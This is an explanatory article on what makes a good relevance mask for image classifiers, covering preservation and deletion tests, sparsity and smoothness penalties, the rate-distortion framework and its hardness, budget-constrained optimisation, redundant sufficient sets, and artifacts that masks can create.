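# What makes a good relevance mask: separating supporting pixels from the rest, and spatial smoothness

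## What a relevance mask is and what is asked of it

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes an image x and returns a number, the class score f_c(x), for each class c on a fixed list. Its decision is the class with the highest score. The scores don't show why the classifier made that decision. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, imagine a data set in which "polar bear" is the only class with snow in its pictures. A classifier could then reach 100% accuracy on polar bears by detecting snow and ignoring the bear, and nobody could tell this from the accuracy.

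A relevance mask shows which pixels of an image support a classifier's decision. It is an array with the height and width of the image and one value from 0 to 1 per pixel, where 1 marks the pixel as supporting the decision and 0 marks it as not supporting it. Researchers commonly want the mask to have two properties. The first is discrimination, which means high values on the supporting pixels (those whose content the classifier needs to keep its score) and low values on all others. The second is spatial smoothness, which means similar values on neighbouring pixels. *Neural Image Compression and Explanation* (Li and Ji, 2019) states both requirements, reserving high values for only the most influential pixels and calling for smoothness within any small region because most natural objects look smooth.

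In *SSplain*, Sunger, Imbiriba and colleagues (2025) ask for the same two properties when they explain a classifier that grades retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature infants. The evidence is in a few of the retina's blood vessels. The thickened, twisted stretches of vessel are continuous, so a mask of scattered dots would be an odd description of them even if every dot lay on the right vessel.

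### The masked image

To test a mask, one edits the image with it. The standard formula works pixel by pixel:

masked image = m·x + (1 − m)·r

Here m is the mask, x is the original image, and r is the content that replaces it where the mask is low. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.8 and its replacement has brightness 0.2. The pixel stays at 0.8 if the mask value is 1, becomes 0.2 if it is 0, and becomes 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35 if it is 0.25.

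*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) proposed a constant average colour, random noise, or a heavy blur of the image as the replacement. (As printed, its blur formula runs the opposite way from the other two, blurring most where the mask is 1.) *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) blurs each pixel more strongly as its mask value falls, which differs from the formula in detail but serves the same purpose. The general formulation in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) multiplies x by m, so the replacement is zero everywhere. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) combines blur with distractor content made by strongly distorting the same image.

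Any choice of r can itself affect the score, because the classifier processes the replacement too. Dabkowski and Gal point out that painting a region green may supply evidence for grass, and so raise the score of animals that often stand on it, such as giraffes.

A yes-or-no mask would be easier to read than one with fractional values, which are used mostly for computational reasons. Even an 8×8 image has 635,376 sets of four pixels, and the eye images of Sunger and colleagues have 50,176 pixels each, so trying every subset is impractical. If the values can vary continuously, a program can improve them in small steps. Some methods then push the values back towards 0 or 1. For a mask value m, *EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) penalises m − m², which is zero only when m is 0 or 1.

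### Preservation and deletion

A mask can be tested by preservation or deletion. Preservation keeps the marked pixels, replaces the rest, and checks whether the class score survives. Deletion replaces the marked pixels and keeps the rest, so that the edited image is (1 − m)·x + m·r, and checks whether the score falls. Fong and Vedaldi formulate both as optimisation problems, which they call games. Dabkowski and Gal describe the goal of preservation as finding the smallest sufficient region, and that of deletion as finding the smallest destroying region.

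Preservation and deletion can produce different masks because images often contain the same evidence several times. Dabkowski and Gal show a photograph of seals in which the smallest sufficient region is tiny, leaving visible only one seal with part of a whiskered face, yet the classifier is still over 90% confident. The smallest destroying region is much larger because it has to remove the evidence for every seal. Passing preservation shows that the marked pixels are enough for the classification, but only deletion tests whether the unmarked pixels are also enough. Fong and colleagues also describe a hybrid that combines the two by maximising the preservation score minus the deletion score.

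Masking sometimes raises the classifier's score. When Suhail and colleagues kept about 5% of the pixels in a photograph of a dog, the classifier's confidence rose from 0.26 to 0.53. They attribute this to the removal of irrelevant background. That is plausible, but their method also rewards a mask for raising the probability of the predicted class, so some rise is unsurprising.

### The three-part objective

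Many relevance masks come from an optimisation. A program starts with some mask, computes how the class score would change with each mask value, and adjusts the values accordingly, over and over. What it maximises usually has the following form, which Fong and colleagues use to sum up the 2017 method:

f_c(m·x + (1 − m)·r) − λ · (mask size) − β · (roughness)

Mask size is the sum of all mask values (the l1 norm) or, in some methods, the number of non-zero values (the l0 norm). A common measure of roughness is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring mask values, though the penalty can take other forms. The researcher chooses the positive weights λ and β.

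Leaving out each term shows what it is for. With the score term alone, a mask of all ones does well because it returns the original image, which has the original score. When Suhail and colleagues trained only with terms that match the classifier's behaviour on the original, the mask spread over nearly the whole picture. Under the l1 norm, the size term adds a penalty of λ for raising a pixel's mask value from 0 to 1, so (roughness aside) the change improves the objective only if the score rises by more than λ. Without the score term, the best mask would be all zeros.

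Most researchers judge a mask by its roughness as well as its score and size. Suhail and colleagues report that the size penalty alone often leaves sparse, disconnected speckles, which the roughness term penalizes. Alzantot, Widdicombe and colleagues (2019) include the term in *NeuroMask* because they want an explanation in terms of objects and their parts, which ungrouped pixels do not provide. Fong and Vedaldi use it because a rough mask can create artifacts, which are patterns absent from the original image that change the score by themselves.

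Later work still combines sparsity and smoothness, with variations. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which unifies many removal-based methods in one framework, describes the l1 and total-variation penalties in the same way, as encouraging sparsity and smoothness. Sunger and colleagues keep the roughness penalty but set a fixed upper limit on mask size instead of penalizing it. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) still uses one loss for sparsity and one for smoothness, but its sparsity loss compares the distribution of mask values with a target distribution instead of adding up the values.

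Its weakness is the choice of λ and β. A class score, a mask size and a sum of differences have no common unit, and Fong and colleagues object that different weights give different masks with no clear way to compare them. The weights Suhail and colleagues use tend to support this objection. In five examples across three classifiers, their weight on mask size ranges from 5.3 for a jackfruit to 80 for a window shade. Even relative to the weight on the predicted label, it varies by a factor of about 3.5.

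### Three masks of equal size

This example compares three masks for an 8×8 image. Masks A and B each have four ones away from the border and zeros elsewhere. The ones form a 2×2 block in A, and no two are adjacent in B. Mask C has the value 0.0625 at all 64 pixels. A mask's roughness is the sum of the absolute differences between the values of horizontally and vertically neighbouring pixels, with each pair counted once.

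| Mask | Size (sum of values) | Roughness | Pixels singled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one 2×2 block | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| B: four isolated ones | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| C: 0.0625 everywhere | 4 | 0 | none |

Each pixel with value 1 in A has two neighbours inside the block and two outside it, so the four pixels contribute 4 × 2 = 8. In B, each pixel with value 1 has four neighbours with value 0, which gives 4 × 4 = 16. In C, all neighbours are equal, which gives 0.

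C is perfectly smooth but useless as an explanation, because it gives every pixel the same relevance. B marks four pixels and is as rough as a mask with four pixels of value 1 can be. A also marks four pixels but is half as rough. Checking whether they are the right four requires the classifier.

The size term subtracts 4λ from the objective for all three masks, so it doesn't affect their ranking. A beats B unless B's masked image scores at least 8β higher. But A's smoothness penalty is 8β larger than that of C, the mask that explains nothing. C's masked image is replacement content with 6.25% of the original mixed in, and C loses to A only if the classifier's score on that image is more than 8β lower than its score on A's. A large β can therefore favor a uniform mask that doesn't separate the supporting pixels from the rest.

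The example also shows how the roughness term favors adjacent pixels. An isolated pixel adds 4β, a second pixel beside it adds 2β, and the pixel that completes a 2×2 block adds nothing, though each pixel adds the same λ for size.

### Masks found by optimisation and maps computed from gradients

An older way of explaining a classifier uses the gradient of the class score, which is the rate at which the score changes when each pixel changes very slightly. It needs no masked image, and one backward pass through the network gives the gradient for all pixels. By comparison, Fong and Vedaldi run 300 optimisation steps per image, and Fong and colleagues run 1,600. Dabkowski and Gal avoid this per-image optimisation by training a second network to produce the mask in a single pass. The gradient method produces a relevance map, whose values can be of any size until they are rescaled to run from 0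 to 1.

A gradient describes how a model's score responds to tiny changes in a pixel, while a mask concerns the effect of replacing the pixel's content. Fong and Vedaldi illustrate the difference with a linear classifier, f(x) = w·x + b. Its gradient is w for every image, so the gradient map gives no information about the particular image. They argue that neural networks have a milder form of this problem, which can explain why gradient maps look diffuse and highlight areas with no obvious information. Conversely, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a pixel can matter a good deal and still have a gradient near zero if the score is locally flat.

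Some methods use masked images without optimising a mask. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) divides the image into 256 patches, switches off random groups of them, and records the class score each time. It then fits a linear regression whose coefficients estimate what each patch contributes, and uses these coefficients as the relevance map.

Researchers want gradient maps to highlight few pixels and to give neighbouring pixels similar relevance, but the calculation of a gradient favours neither property. Alzantot and colleagues find plain gradient maps too noisy to read. Sunger and colleagues find that multiplying each pixel by its gradient gives a sparse map in roughly the right areas, but a highly fragmented one. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) trains classifiers to have the desired properties.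 On images it penalises differences between the relevance of neighbouring pixels, and on health data it rewards models in which a few inputs have most of the relevance. When a mask is optimised, both requirements are included in the objective and the classifier is left unchanged.

### Two pairs of terms that are easy to confuse

A discriminative mask gives high values to the pixels that support the prediction and low values to the rest. "Discriminative" also often describes a map that changes when the class to be explained changes, for example from "cat" to "dog". A mask can have one property without the other. Dabkowski and Gal trained a network to take an image and a class and return the mask for that class. At first they always supplied the correct label, and the network came to ignore the label and always cover the dominant object. Such a network might outline a cat flawlessly but return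 the same outline for the dog beside it. They fixed this by supplying a false class in 30% of training cases and applying only the size penalty in those cases, which makes an empty mask the best output. Fong and colleagues cite findings that some gradient methods also give the same map whichever class they are supposed to explain.

The other pair is spatial smoothness, which compares neighbouring pixels within one mask, and stability, which compares the maps of two similar images. Sarpong and Commey express stability as a Lipschitz condition: for some finite L, the maps φ of any two images x₁ and x₂ satisfy ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖ ≤ L·‖x₁ − x₂‖, so a small change in the image can cause only a small change in the map. A method that returned mask B for every image would be perfectly stable, although its mask would always be rough. If a method returned mask A but moved the block to the opposite corner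 after an invisible change to the image, it would be very unstable even though both masks were equally smooth.

SmoothGrad, a well-known refinement of gradient maps, averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the image. Despite its name, it does not average a pixel with its neighbours, so Sarpong and Commey treat it as a response to poor stability. They also report that its maps contain much less fine-grained noise than raw gradients, so work on stability can also improve spatial smoothness.

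## Separating the supporting pixels from the rest

The supporting pixels can be either the smallest sufficient region, which preserves the classification on its own, or the smallest destroying region, whose removal prevents it. Dabkowski and Gal show a seal photograph in which the two regions differ greatly in size, and add that even a person would have trouble recognising what is visible in the sufficient region.

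A made-up classifier shows why the two regions differ in size. Suppose a picture contains three seal faces of 10 pixels each, and the classifier outputs "seal" whenever at least 4 pixels of any one face are visible. The smallest sufficient region then has 4 pixels. The smallest region whose removal destroys the classification has 21, because 7 pixels must be removed from each face to leave only 3 visible. Adding a fourth face would increase the destroying region to 28 pixels but leave the sufficient region at 4.

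In this example, every region whose removal destroys the classification overlaps every region that suffices for it. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, prove this for all monotonic classifiers, which never lose the class when more of the original image becomes visible. If the two regions shared no pixels, removing the first would leave the second visible, and the classifier would still assign the class.

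Real image classifiers are not monotonic, however, so a region that is sufficient for a label is sufficient only with particular content around it. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels in a ladybug photograph that the network ResNet50 classifies as "ladybug". When they added a few more pixels from the same photograph (the paper gives both 10 and 20), the output changed to "eft", a young newt. ResNet50 classifies the complete photograph as "ladybug" again.

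Dabkowski and Gal look for one mask that does well on both definitions. They minimise

λ₁·(roughness) + λ₂·(mean mask value) − log f_c(kept part) + λ₃·f_c(remaining part)^λ₄

where the remaining part is the image after removal of the marked pixels. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they set λ₃ to 5 and λ₄ to 0.3. The small exponent matters when the class probability of the remaining part is already low. A fall from 0.01 to 0.001 hardly changes the probability itself, but it halves the penalty, from 0.25 to 0.13 (before multiplying by λ₃). Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, use another deletion term. They want the classifier's output on the remaining part to be as undecided as possible, with probability spread evenly over all classes.

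Kelly and Chockler call a set of pixels complete if it is both sufficient and necessary, and no smaller part of it is both. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses the same definition for medical images. Averaged over three classifiers and three data sets, Kelly and Chockler's sufficient sets cover about 4% of the image, while complete sets that also reproduce the original confidence cover about 53%.

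Much of that gap can come from requiring the pixels to reproduce the original confidence. In one photograph of a washbasin, the original confidence is 0.6. The sufficient set gives only 0.04, although "washbasin" is still the top class, and a complete set gives 0.757. To bring the confidence down to 0.6, Kelly and Chockler had to add pixels until 82% of the image was visible. Calling all of these supporting pixels would be odd, since some of them lower the score.

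### The rate-distortion definition

The definitions so far rely on one choice of replacement content. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, average over many random replacements instead. They keep the pixels in a set S, fill all the others with random values, and measure how far the class score moves. The expected distortion of S is

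D(S) = E[½·(f_c(x) − f_c(y))²]

where x is the original image, y is the partly randomised image, and E is the average over the random values. The supporting set is the smallest S that keeps the distortion within a chosen limit ε:

R(ε) = the smallest number of pixels in any S with D(S) ≤ ε

The terms come from the theory of data compression, where the rate is the amount of data sent and the distortion is the error in the reconstruction. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta (2021), in *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe*, illustrate the idea with an example. Alice has a picture that a classifier labels "monkey" and may send Bob only a limited number of its pixels. Bob fills the gaps with random values and runs the same classifier. Alice does best by sending the pixels that mattered most for "monkey".

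Suppose the original score is 0.9, and with S fixed, half of the random fillings give 0.9 and the other half 0.5. The distortion is ½ × (½ × 0 + ½ × 0.4²) = 0.04. Half of this comes from the drop in the average score to 0.7, and half from the variation around that average. A set of pixels that preserves the score only on average therefore still has some distortion.

The squared difference also counts a rise in the score as an error. With a single fixed filling, the washbasin's increase from 0.6 to 0.757 would be a distortion of about 0.012, whereas Dabkowski and Gal's objective rewards it. The rate-distortion definition is better for finding what produced this particular score, and Dabkowski and Gal's objective is better for finding the strongest evidence for the class.

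### Why the smallest set is hard to find

Macdonald and colleagues study how hard the problem is in a simplified setting, where each pixel is 0 or 1 and the classifier outputs yes or no. A set of pixels S is δ-relevant if randomizing the other pixels leaves the output unchanged with probability at least δ. A changed output contributes ½ to the distortion D(S) and an unchanged one contributes 0, so this is equivalent to D(S) ≤ (1 − δ)/2. For δ = 0.9, the limit is 0.05.

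For any δ from ½ up to but not including 1, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k pixels exists is complete for the complexity class NP^PP. It involves searching through the possible sets and, for each one, working out a probability over all possible fillings. Thirty free pixels already have about a billion fillings. Computer scientists believe NP^PP is much harder than NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

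Approximating the smallest set of supporting pixels is also hard in the worst case. Marking the whole image gives a set at most d times as large as the smallest one, where d is the number of pixels. Macdonald and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α), for any α between 0 and 1. Since α can be very close to 0, this rules out nearly any improvement on the guarantee from marking everything.

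The proof builds a classifier from a logical formula. Finding a solution, meaning values that make the formula true, is a standard NP-hard problem. The classifier outputs yes if one block of pixels encodes a solution, or if every pixel in a second, much longer block is 1. The image consists entirely of ones, so the output is yes. If the formula has a solution, fixing a few pixels in the short block is enough to make a yes very likely. Otherwise, nearly all of the long block must be fixed. An algorithm that could reliably find a set of pixels close to the smallest that suffices would therefore reveal whether the formula has a solution.

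The theorems apply to Boolean circuits with uniformly random fillings. They matter for image classifiers because neural networks of constant depth and moderate size can compute these circuits, at least with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. But the theorems are worst-case results, and the hard cases are built around a logic puzzle. It remains open whether small supporting sets are also hard to find for a network trained on photographs and an ordinary image. Macdonald and colleagues conclude only that heuristics are justified.

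Heuristics can be fast. ReX, a tool that Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, divides the image into four parts, tests every combination of visible parts, and splits the useful parts further. It repeats this from different random divisions, ranks the pixels by their estimated responsibility for the class, and adds them in that order until the model predicts the class again. Kelly and Chockler build on ReX. They prove that the exact versions of their problems are co-NP-complete, but their method takes about 6 seconds per image for ResNet50 and finds sets that are approximately minimal.

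### Penalties, gates and budgets

To obtain a problem that gradient descent can handle, the 2019 paper by Macdonald and colleagues replaces the set S with a mask m whose values run from 0 to 1. The number of pixels becomes the l1 norm, and the objective becomes

minimise D(m) + λ·‖m‖₁

The replacement content is Gaussian noise whose mean and covariance come from the training images. Sampling enough noise images at every step would be slow, so the method tracks only the mean and variance of the signal through the network, treating the distribution at each layer as Gaussian. The mask starts at 0.2 everywhere. The weight λ is 0.5 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 0.05 for STL-10, a set of colour photographs, with each value tuned on a single image. Because λ controls the mask size only indirectly, getting a mask of a given size requires trying several values.

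The l0 norm counts non-zero values, so a mask value of 0.01 counts as much as a value of 1. Gradient descent can't use this count directly, because the count stays constant until a value reaches zero and then jumps. Li and Ji therefore use a random gate for each pixel. In the simplest version, the gate of pixel j is 1 with probability π_j and 0 otherwise. The expected number of ones is the sum of the π_j, which changes smoothly with the probabilities.

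The expected classification loss is still out of reach, since it averages over every combination of gates. Li and Ji therefore use a smoother gate, known as the hard concrete distribution:

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2·σ((log u − log(1 − u) + log α)/β) − 0.1))

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is 2/3. The program adjusts α separately for each pixel. Stretching the range to between −0.1 and 1.1 and then clipping the result to between 0 and 1 makes gates of exactly 0 or 1 possible. When log α is 0, the gate is exactly 0 in about 17% of draws and exactly 1 in another 17%. When log α is 3, it is exactly 1 in about 80% of draws and exactly 0 in about 1%. The size penalty is the sum of each gate's probability of being non-zero.

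After training, Li and Ji drop the random term. The final mask is exactly 0 where log α is below about −1.6, exactly 1 where it is above about 1.6, and fractional in between.

The 2021 paper by Macdonald and colleagues replaces the penalty with a budget:

minimise D(m) subject to ‖m‖₁ ≤ k and 0 ≤ m ≤ 1

They solve it with the Frank-Wolfe method, an optimisation algorithm from 1956. At each step, the program computes how the distortion would change with each mask value. It then forms a target mask v with ones at the k pixels where an increase would reduce the distortion most, and zeros elsewhere. If an increase would help at fewer than k pixels, v has fewer ones. Finally, the program moves the current mask part of the way towards the target:

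new m = m + η·(v − m)

Suppose there are four pixels, the budget is 2, and the current mask is 0.5 everywhere. If the gradient of the distortion is (−0.9, −0.1, −0.5, 0.2), the target is (1, 0, 1, 0). A step of η = 0.5 gives (0.75, 0.25, 0.75, 0.25), which still sums to 2. The mask never exceeds the budget because it is always a weighted average of masks within the budget. Projected gradient descent, the usual alternative, may step outside the budget and then needs a separate calculation to return.

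### What the Frank-Wolfe experiments found

Macdonald and colleagues tested the budget method on the networks from the 2019 paper. The MNIST network has a test accuracy of 99% and takes 784 inputs, one per pixel. The STL-10 network has a test accuracy of 93.5% and takes 150,528 inputs, because each of its 50,176 pixels has three colour values. For each data set they used 50 test images, five per class. They started from random noise and restored the original values in order of relevance, recording the distortion and accuracy as they went. They averaged the results over 512 noise samples per image for MNIST and 64 for STL-10.

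A mask optimised for one budget had low distortion at that size but did worse at others. Averaging the masks for several budgets largely removed this weakness. On STL-10, averaging over 15 budgets from 2,000 to 50,000 values beat the l1-penalty method at every size. Frank-Wolfe also beat projected gradient descent on STL-10 until about 40% of the values were restored, but its advantage on MNIST was slight. On both data sets, the rate-distortion methods clearly outperformed the established methods tested, including gradient maps and SmoothGrad.

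The last result is weaker than it looks, because the test measures essentially the quantity that the rate-distortion methods minimise, while the other methods have different aims. It shows that the optimisation works and that the older maps do poorly on this particular criterion, but not that the criterion is the right one.

The masks themselves support the budget approach somewhat better. As the budget grew, new pixels joined the marked set and the earlier ones mostly stayed, which makes the choice of k less critical. On a photograph of a horse, the mask first covered parts of the head and front legs, then more of the body. The l1-penalty mask, closest in sparsity to the budget mask with k = 2,000, was less concentrated on any part of the animal. The method also converges quickly. The authors allowed up to 2,000 steps, but in their MNIST example the mask looks the same after 50 steps as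 after 200.

They also tried to optimise the order of the pixels directly, which gave the best results on MNIST. This needs a matrix with one row and one column per input. For MNIST that is about 615,000 entries, but for STL-10 it would be almost 23 billion, and they didn't attempt it.

A researcher who uses a budget must still decide how many pixels to look for, and a number that is generous for one classifier may be too small for another. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, used ReX to find minimal sufficient sets for 15 classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet images. The average set covered about 5% of the image for one ConvNeXt model and 25% for an Inception-ResNet model. All 15 classifiers had larger sets on average for the images they got wrong. For one model, the average was 7.5% for images it classified correctly and 12.2% for those it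 didn't.

### Small does not mean sharp

A mask can have a small l1 norm without separating the supporting pixels from the rest. In the 8×8 example from the previous section, the 2×2 block and the uniform mask of 0.0625 have the same l1 norm, but their l0 norms are 4 and 64. An l0 penalty therefore favors the block, but with an l1 penalty or a budget, only the score term can distinguish the two masks.

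The score term usually rules out a very faint uniform mask, because hardly anything of the original image remains. It is less reliable when the mask size is larger. For example, with black as the replacement content, a uniform mask of 0.25 shows the whole photograph at a quarter of its brightness. A classifier may well recognise this, and the size penalty is no higher than for a sharp mask that covers a quarter of the image.

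The l1 penalty somewhat tends to produce zeros and ones. A pixel's mask value rises while the drop in distortion per unit of mask value exceeds λ and falls when the drop is smaller, so it settles between 0 and 1 only where the drop equals λ. This can easily happen if the first part of a pixel's contrast restores most of the score and the rest adds little.

The Frank-Wolfe method has a stronger tendency of this kind because every target mask consists of zeros and ones. With the paper's basic step size, 1/√(t + 1) at step t, the starting mask makes up only about 2% of the result after five steps. Pixels in every target approach 1 and pixels in none approach 0, but pixels in only some targets end up in between, so a sharp mask still isn't guaranteed.

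Stalder and colleagues add an explicit pressure. Like Dabkowski and Gal, they train a network to produce the masks, and they penalise the mean mask value. They also set a minimum area a and a maximum area b, both as fractions of the image, by extending a constraint from Fong and colleagues that sorts the mask values by size. With Z pixels, the additional penalty is

(1/Z) · [sum of (1 − value) over the Z·a largest values + sum of the values outside the Z·b largest]

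For an 8×8 mask with a minimum of 4 pixels and a maximum of 16, the 2×2 block has a penalty of 0. The uniform mask has a penalty of (4 × 0.9375 + 48 × 0.0625)/64, or about 0.105, because its four largest values should be 1 and its 48 smallest should be 0. The bounds don't penalize the 12 values in between, although the penalty on the mean still pushes them down.

Stalder and colleagues credit the area bounds, together with the smoothness term, with sharp transitions between 0 and 1, and they describe their masks as effectively binary. Suhail and colleagues use the penalty m − m² to push each pixel toward 0 or 1 without fixing an area. A minimum area forces the mask to mark that much of the image even if the classifier relies on less. Neither penalty helps identify which pixels should be 1, so a mask can be fully binary and still mark the wrong pixels. The selection has to come from the score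 terms.

### When several sets are sufficient

Everything so far assumes there is only one supporting set. In the made-up seal example, any 4 of the 10 pixels in any of the three faces are sufficient, which makes 630 different smallest sufficient sets. A preservation mask that marks one of these sets is correct, but it gives the other 26 face pixels a value of 0, which doesn't mean that the classifier doesn't use them.

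*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) shows that an image with n pixels can have as many minimal sufficient sets as there are ways to choose half of its pixels. Its example is a classifier that checks whether at least half of an image is green. If the whole image is green, any half of its pixels is a minimal sufficient set. Even an 8×8 image has about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ such sets.

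Most of these sets differ by a few pixels, so a reader would learn nothing new from them. Sets with little or no overlap are a more serious problem. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, looked for such sets in the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They divided each image into 49 patches and searched for minimal groups of patches that kept at least 90% of the original confidence. For 80% of the images, 10 patches or fewer were enough, at most about a fifth of the area.

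Their most thorough search found an average of 1.87 groups per image when the groups could share no patch, and 4.51 when they could share one. The 1.87 figure is doubtful because another table in the same paper, also for groups that share no patch, reports exactly one group in 79% of images and exactly two in 15%, which would put the average closer to 1.2.

Chockler, Kelly and Kroening repeated the exercise with their own tool, MultEX, which isn't tied to a grid. MultEX starts from a ranking of the pixels by responsibility and reveals a circular area at a random position. If the model doesn't predict the class from that area, MultEX enlarges the circle, and if that fails, moves it towards pixels with higher responsibility. Once the model predicts the class, MultEX removes the surplus pixels. On about 3,900 ImageNet photographs with ResNet50, it found at least two non-overlapping sufficient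 sets for 92% of the images. The share fell to 48% when the sets also had to keep 90% of the original confidence, so redundancy is common under both definitions of "sufficient" but much less so under the stricter one.

In one of their examples, ResNet50 classifies a photograph of a tennis player as "racket". Two separate regions that include part of the racket are each sufficient for this classification, with a confidence of about 0.23. A piece of the player's shorts is also sufficient, with a confidence of 0.25. A single mask on the racket would suggest that the classifier had learned the right thing. The result for the shorts suggests that it may rely on them too, but doesn't prove that they influence the decision on the full photograph, because the test surrounded them with blank replacement content.

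The same problem complicates comparisons between classifiers. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake show a seashell for which most of their classifiers have a minimal sufficient set near the top of the shell, while ResNet152's is elsewhere. But they compare only the highest-ranked set for each classifier, and they warn that this set may not be the only relevant information. ResNet152 might also have a lower-ranked sufficient set near the top of the shell.

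A deletion mask reveals some of this redundancy because it has to disable every sufficient set, but it merges the sets into one area and doesn't show that each would be enough alone. Shitole and colleagues instead report several sets, arranged in a graph that shows how the confidence falls as patches are removed. In a study with 100 participants, people who saw these graphs were significantly better than people who saw ordinary relevance maps at predicting which of two partly covered images would get the higher score. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) also collects as many sufficient sets per image as its search can find, using irregular regions that follow the image content instead of square patches.

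## Why neighbouring pixels should have similar relevance

There are three reasons to want a smooth mask, and they justify different amounts of smoothness. First, if every pixel has its own mask value, the mask can change the score by creating a pattern that was never in the image, and smoothness makes this harder. Second, the evidence in a photograph usually lies in connected parts of objects. Third, people may find grouped pixels easier to understand than scattered ones.

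### How a mask can create a pattern

If every pixel in a patch of sky has brightness 0.8 and the replacement content is a constant grey of 0.3, a mask that alternates between 1 and 0 from one column to the next creates stripes that are in neither the sky nor the replacement. With a white image and a black replacement, the masked image is identical to the mask, so the right mask can produce any greyscale picture.

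An optimiser can produce such a pattern without anyone asking for one. If y_j is the brightness of pixel j in the masked image, the optimiser adjusts the mask value m_j according to the rate

∂f_c/∂m_j = (∂f_c/∂y_j) · (x_j − r_j)

The first factor is the classifier's current sensitivity to the pixel, and the second is the difference between the pixel's original and replacement values. Neither depends on whether the original pixel was evidence for the class. In a deletion test, the program therefore changes any pixel if doing so lowers the score, including pixels in an empty sky.

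The alterations can be tiny because there are so many pixels. Suppose an image has 224×224 = 50,176 pixels and the replacement is darker than the image everywhere, so masking can only darken. Suppose darkening a pixel by 0.02 lowers the log-odds of the class (the logarithm of its odds) by 0.0002 for a random half of the pixels and raises it by the same amount for the rest. A mask that darkens only the pixels in the first half, each by 0.02, lowers the log-odds by 25,088 × 0.0002, or about 5. This reduces the probability of the class from 99% to about 40%.

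The size penalty doesn't prevent this. If the image and the replacement differ by 0.5, the mask has to fall by 0.04 at each of the 25,088 pixels, a total of about 1,004. Deleting an object that covers a tenth of the image requires a total of about 5,018. The optimiser can therefore lower the score with a fifth of the penalty, without deleting the object.

Now suppose that all the pixels in each 8×8 block must change together, which leaves 784 free values. Most of the 64 effects in a block cancel out, and darkening only the blocks with a useful net effect lowers the log-odds by about 0.5, so the probability stays above 98%. In real classifiers, neighbouring pixels are likely to have similar effects, so less would cancel, but cancellation is the basic reason a smooth mask is harder to misuse.

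### The espresso, the tabby cat and the barn

Fong and Vedaldi show two deletion masks that went wrong in this way. The network GoogLeNet recognised a cup of espresso with a score of 0.9964, which fell to 0.0000 when the mask added swirls along the rim. The score for a maypole photograph fell from 0.9568 to 0.0000 when the mask put sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky and left the pole in place. Someone who read this second mask as a map of relevant pixels would conclude that GoogLeNet recognises maypoles by the sky.

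The maypole mask replaced pixels with a constant colour. Fong and Vedaldi find that constant colours and noise produce artifacts more easily than blur does, because they allow sharp contrasts. They present both examples as failures of an objective without a roughness penalty. However, the settings printed under the pictures include one, and for the maypole its weight is the same as in their standard method. If those settings are correct, the penalty alone was not enough. Their standard method also uses blur, randomly shifts the image by a few pixels at each step, and optimises a 28×28 mask, which is then enlarged and blurred.

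The mask that Dabkowski and Gal computed for a photograph of a tabby cat is harder to spot. The classifier was highly confident about the original, but it no longer recognises a tabby cat in the masked picture, which looks almost unchanged to a person. The replacement value was zero everywhere. The mask makes many tiny changes and gives no useful information about where the evidence for the cat was.

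Artifacts can also create evidence for a class. In *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) optimised a preservation mask without any smoothness constraint for a photograph that the classifier correctly labels "barn". The result contains the outlines of a barn that isn't in the photograph. A preservation test would count this as a success because the classifier still labels the masked image "barn". Replacing the masked-out pixels with random noise did not prevent the artifact, even though each of the 300 optimisation steps averaged the score over 16 noise samples.

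Kolek and colleagues define artifacts as edges that appear in the masked image but not in the original, and they use this definition to score masks. It suits the barn better than the cat, whose alterations may be too faint for an edge detector. They also compared methods on 500 images and found very many artificial edges in masks made without smoothness constraints, so the barn was not an isolated case.

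The smoothness a mask needs to be valid depends on what replaces the removed pixels. Dabkowski and Gal note that using a heavily blurred copy of the image as the replacement makes fine patterns harder to create, but removes little evidence from pictures with few fine details, such as seashores and mountains. They conclude that artifacts can still occur with a well-chosen replacement and that some smoothing is needed. They also note that a mask optimised for a single image needs such a large roughness penalty that it comes out blurry and imprecise. Validity justifies only enough smoothness to prevent the artifacts, and none if something else prevents them.

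Smoothness also leaves part of the validity problem unsolved. A photograph with a smooth grey patch in the middle is still unlike anything the classifier saw in training. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) raises this objection to deletion tests in general. It instead fills the region with the matching pixels of a paired source image, which is possible for edited pictures but not for an ordinary photograph without such a pair.

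### Evidence in connected parts

A smoothness requirement can also express an assumption about images, namely that relevant pixels tend to be next to each other. An 8×8 image has 635,376 sets of four pixels, and only 49 of them are 2×2 blocks. If the evidence is a block, a method that prefers blocks has far fewer chances to pick a wrong set that happens to score well.

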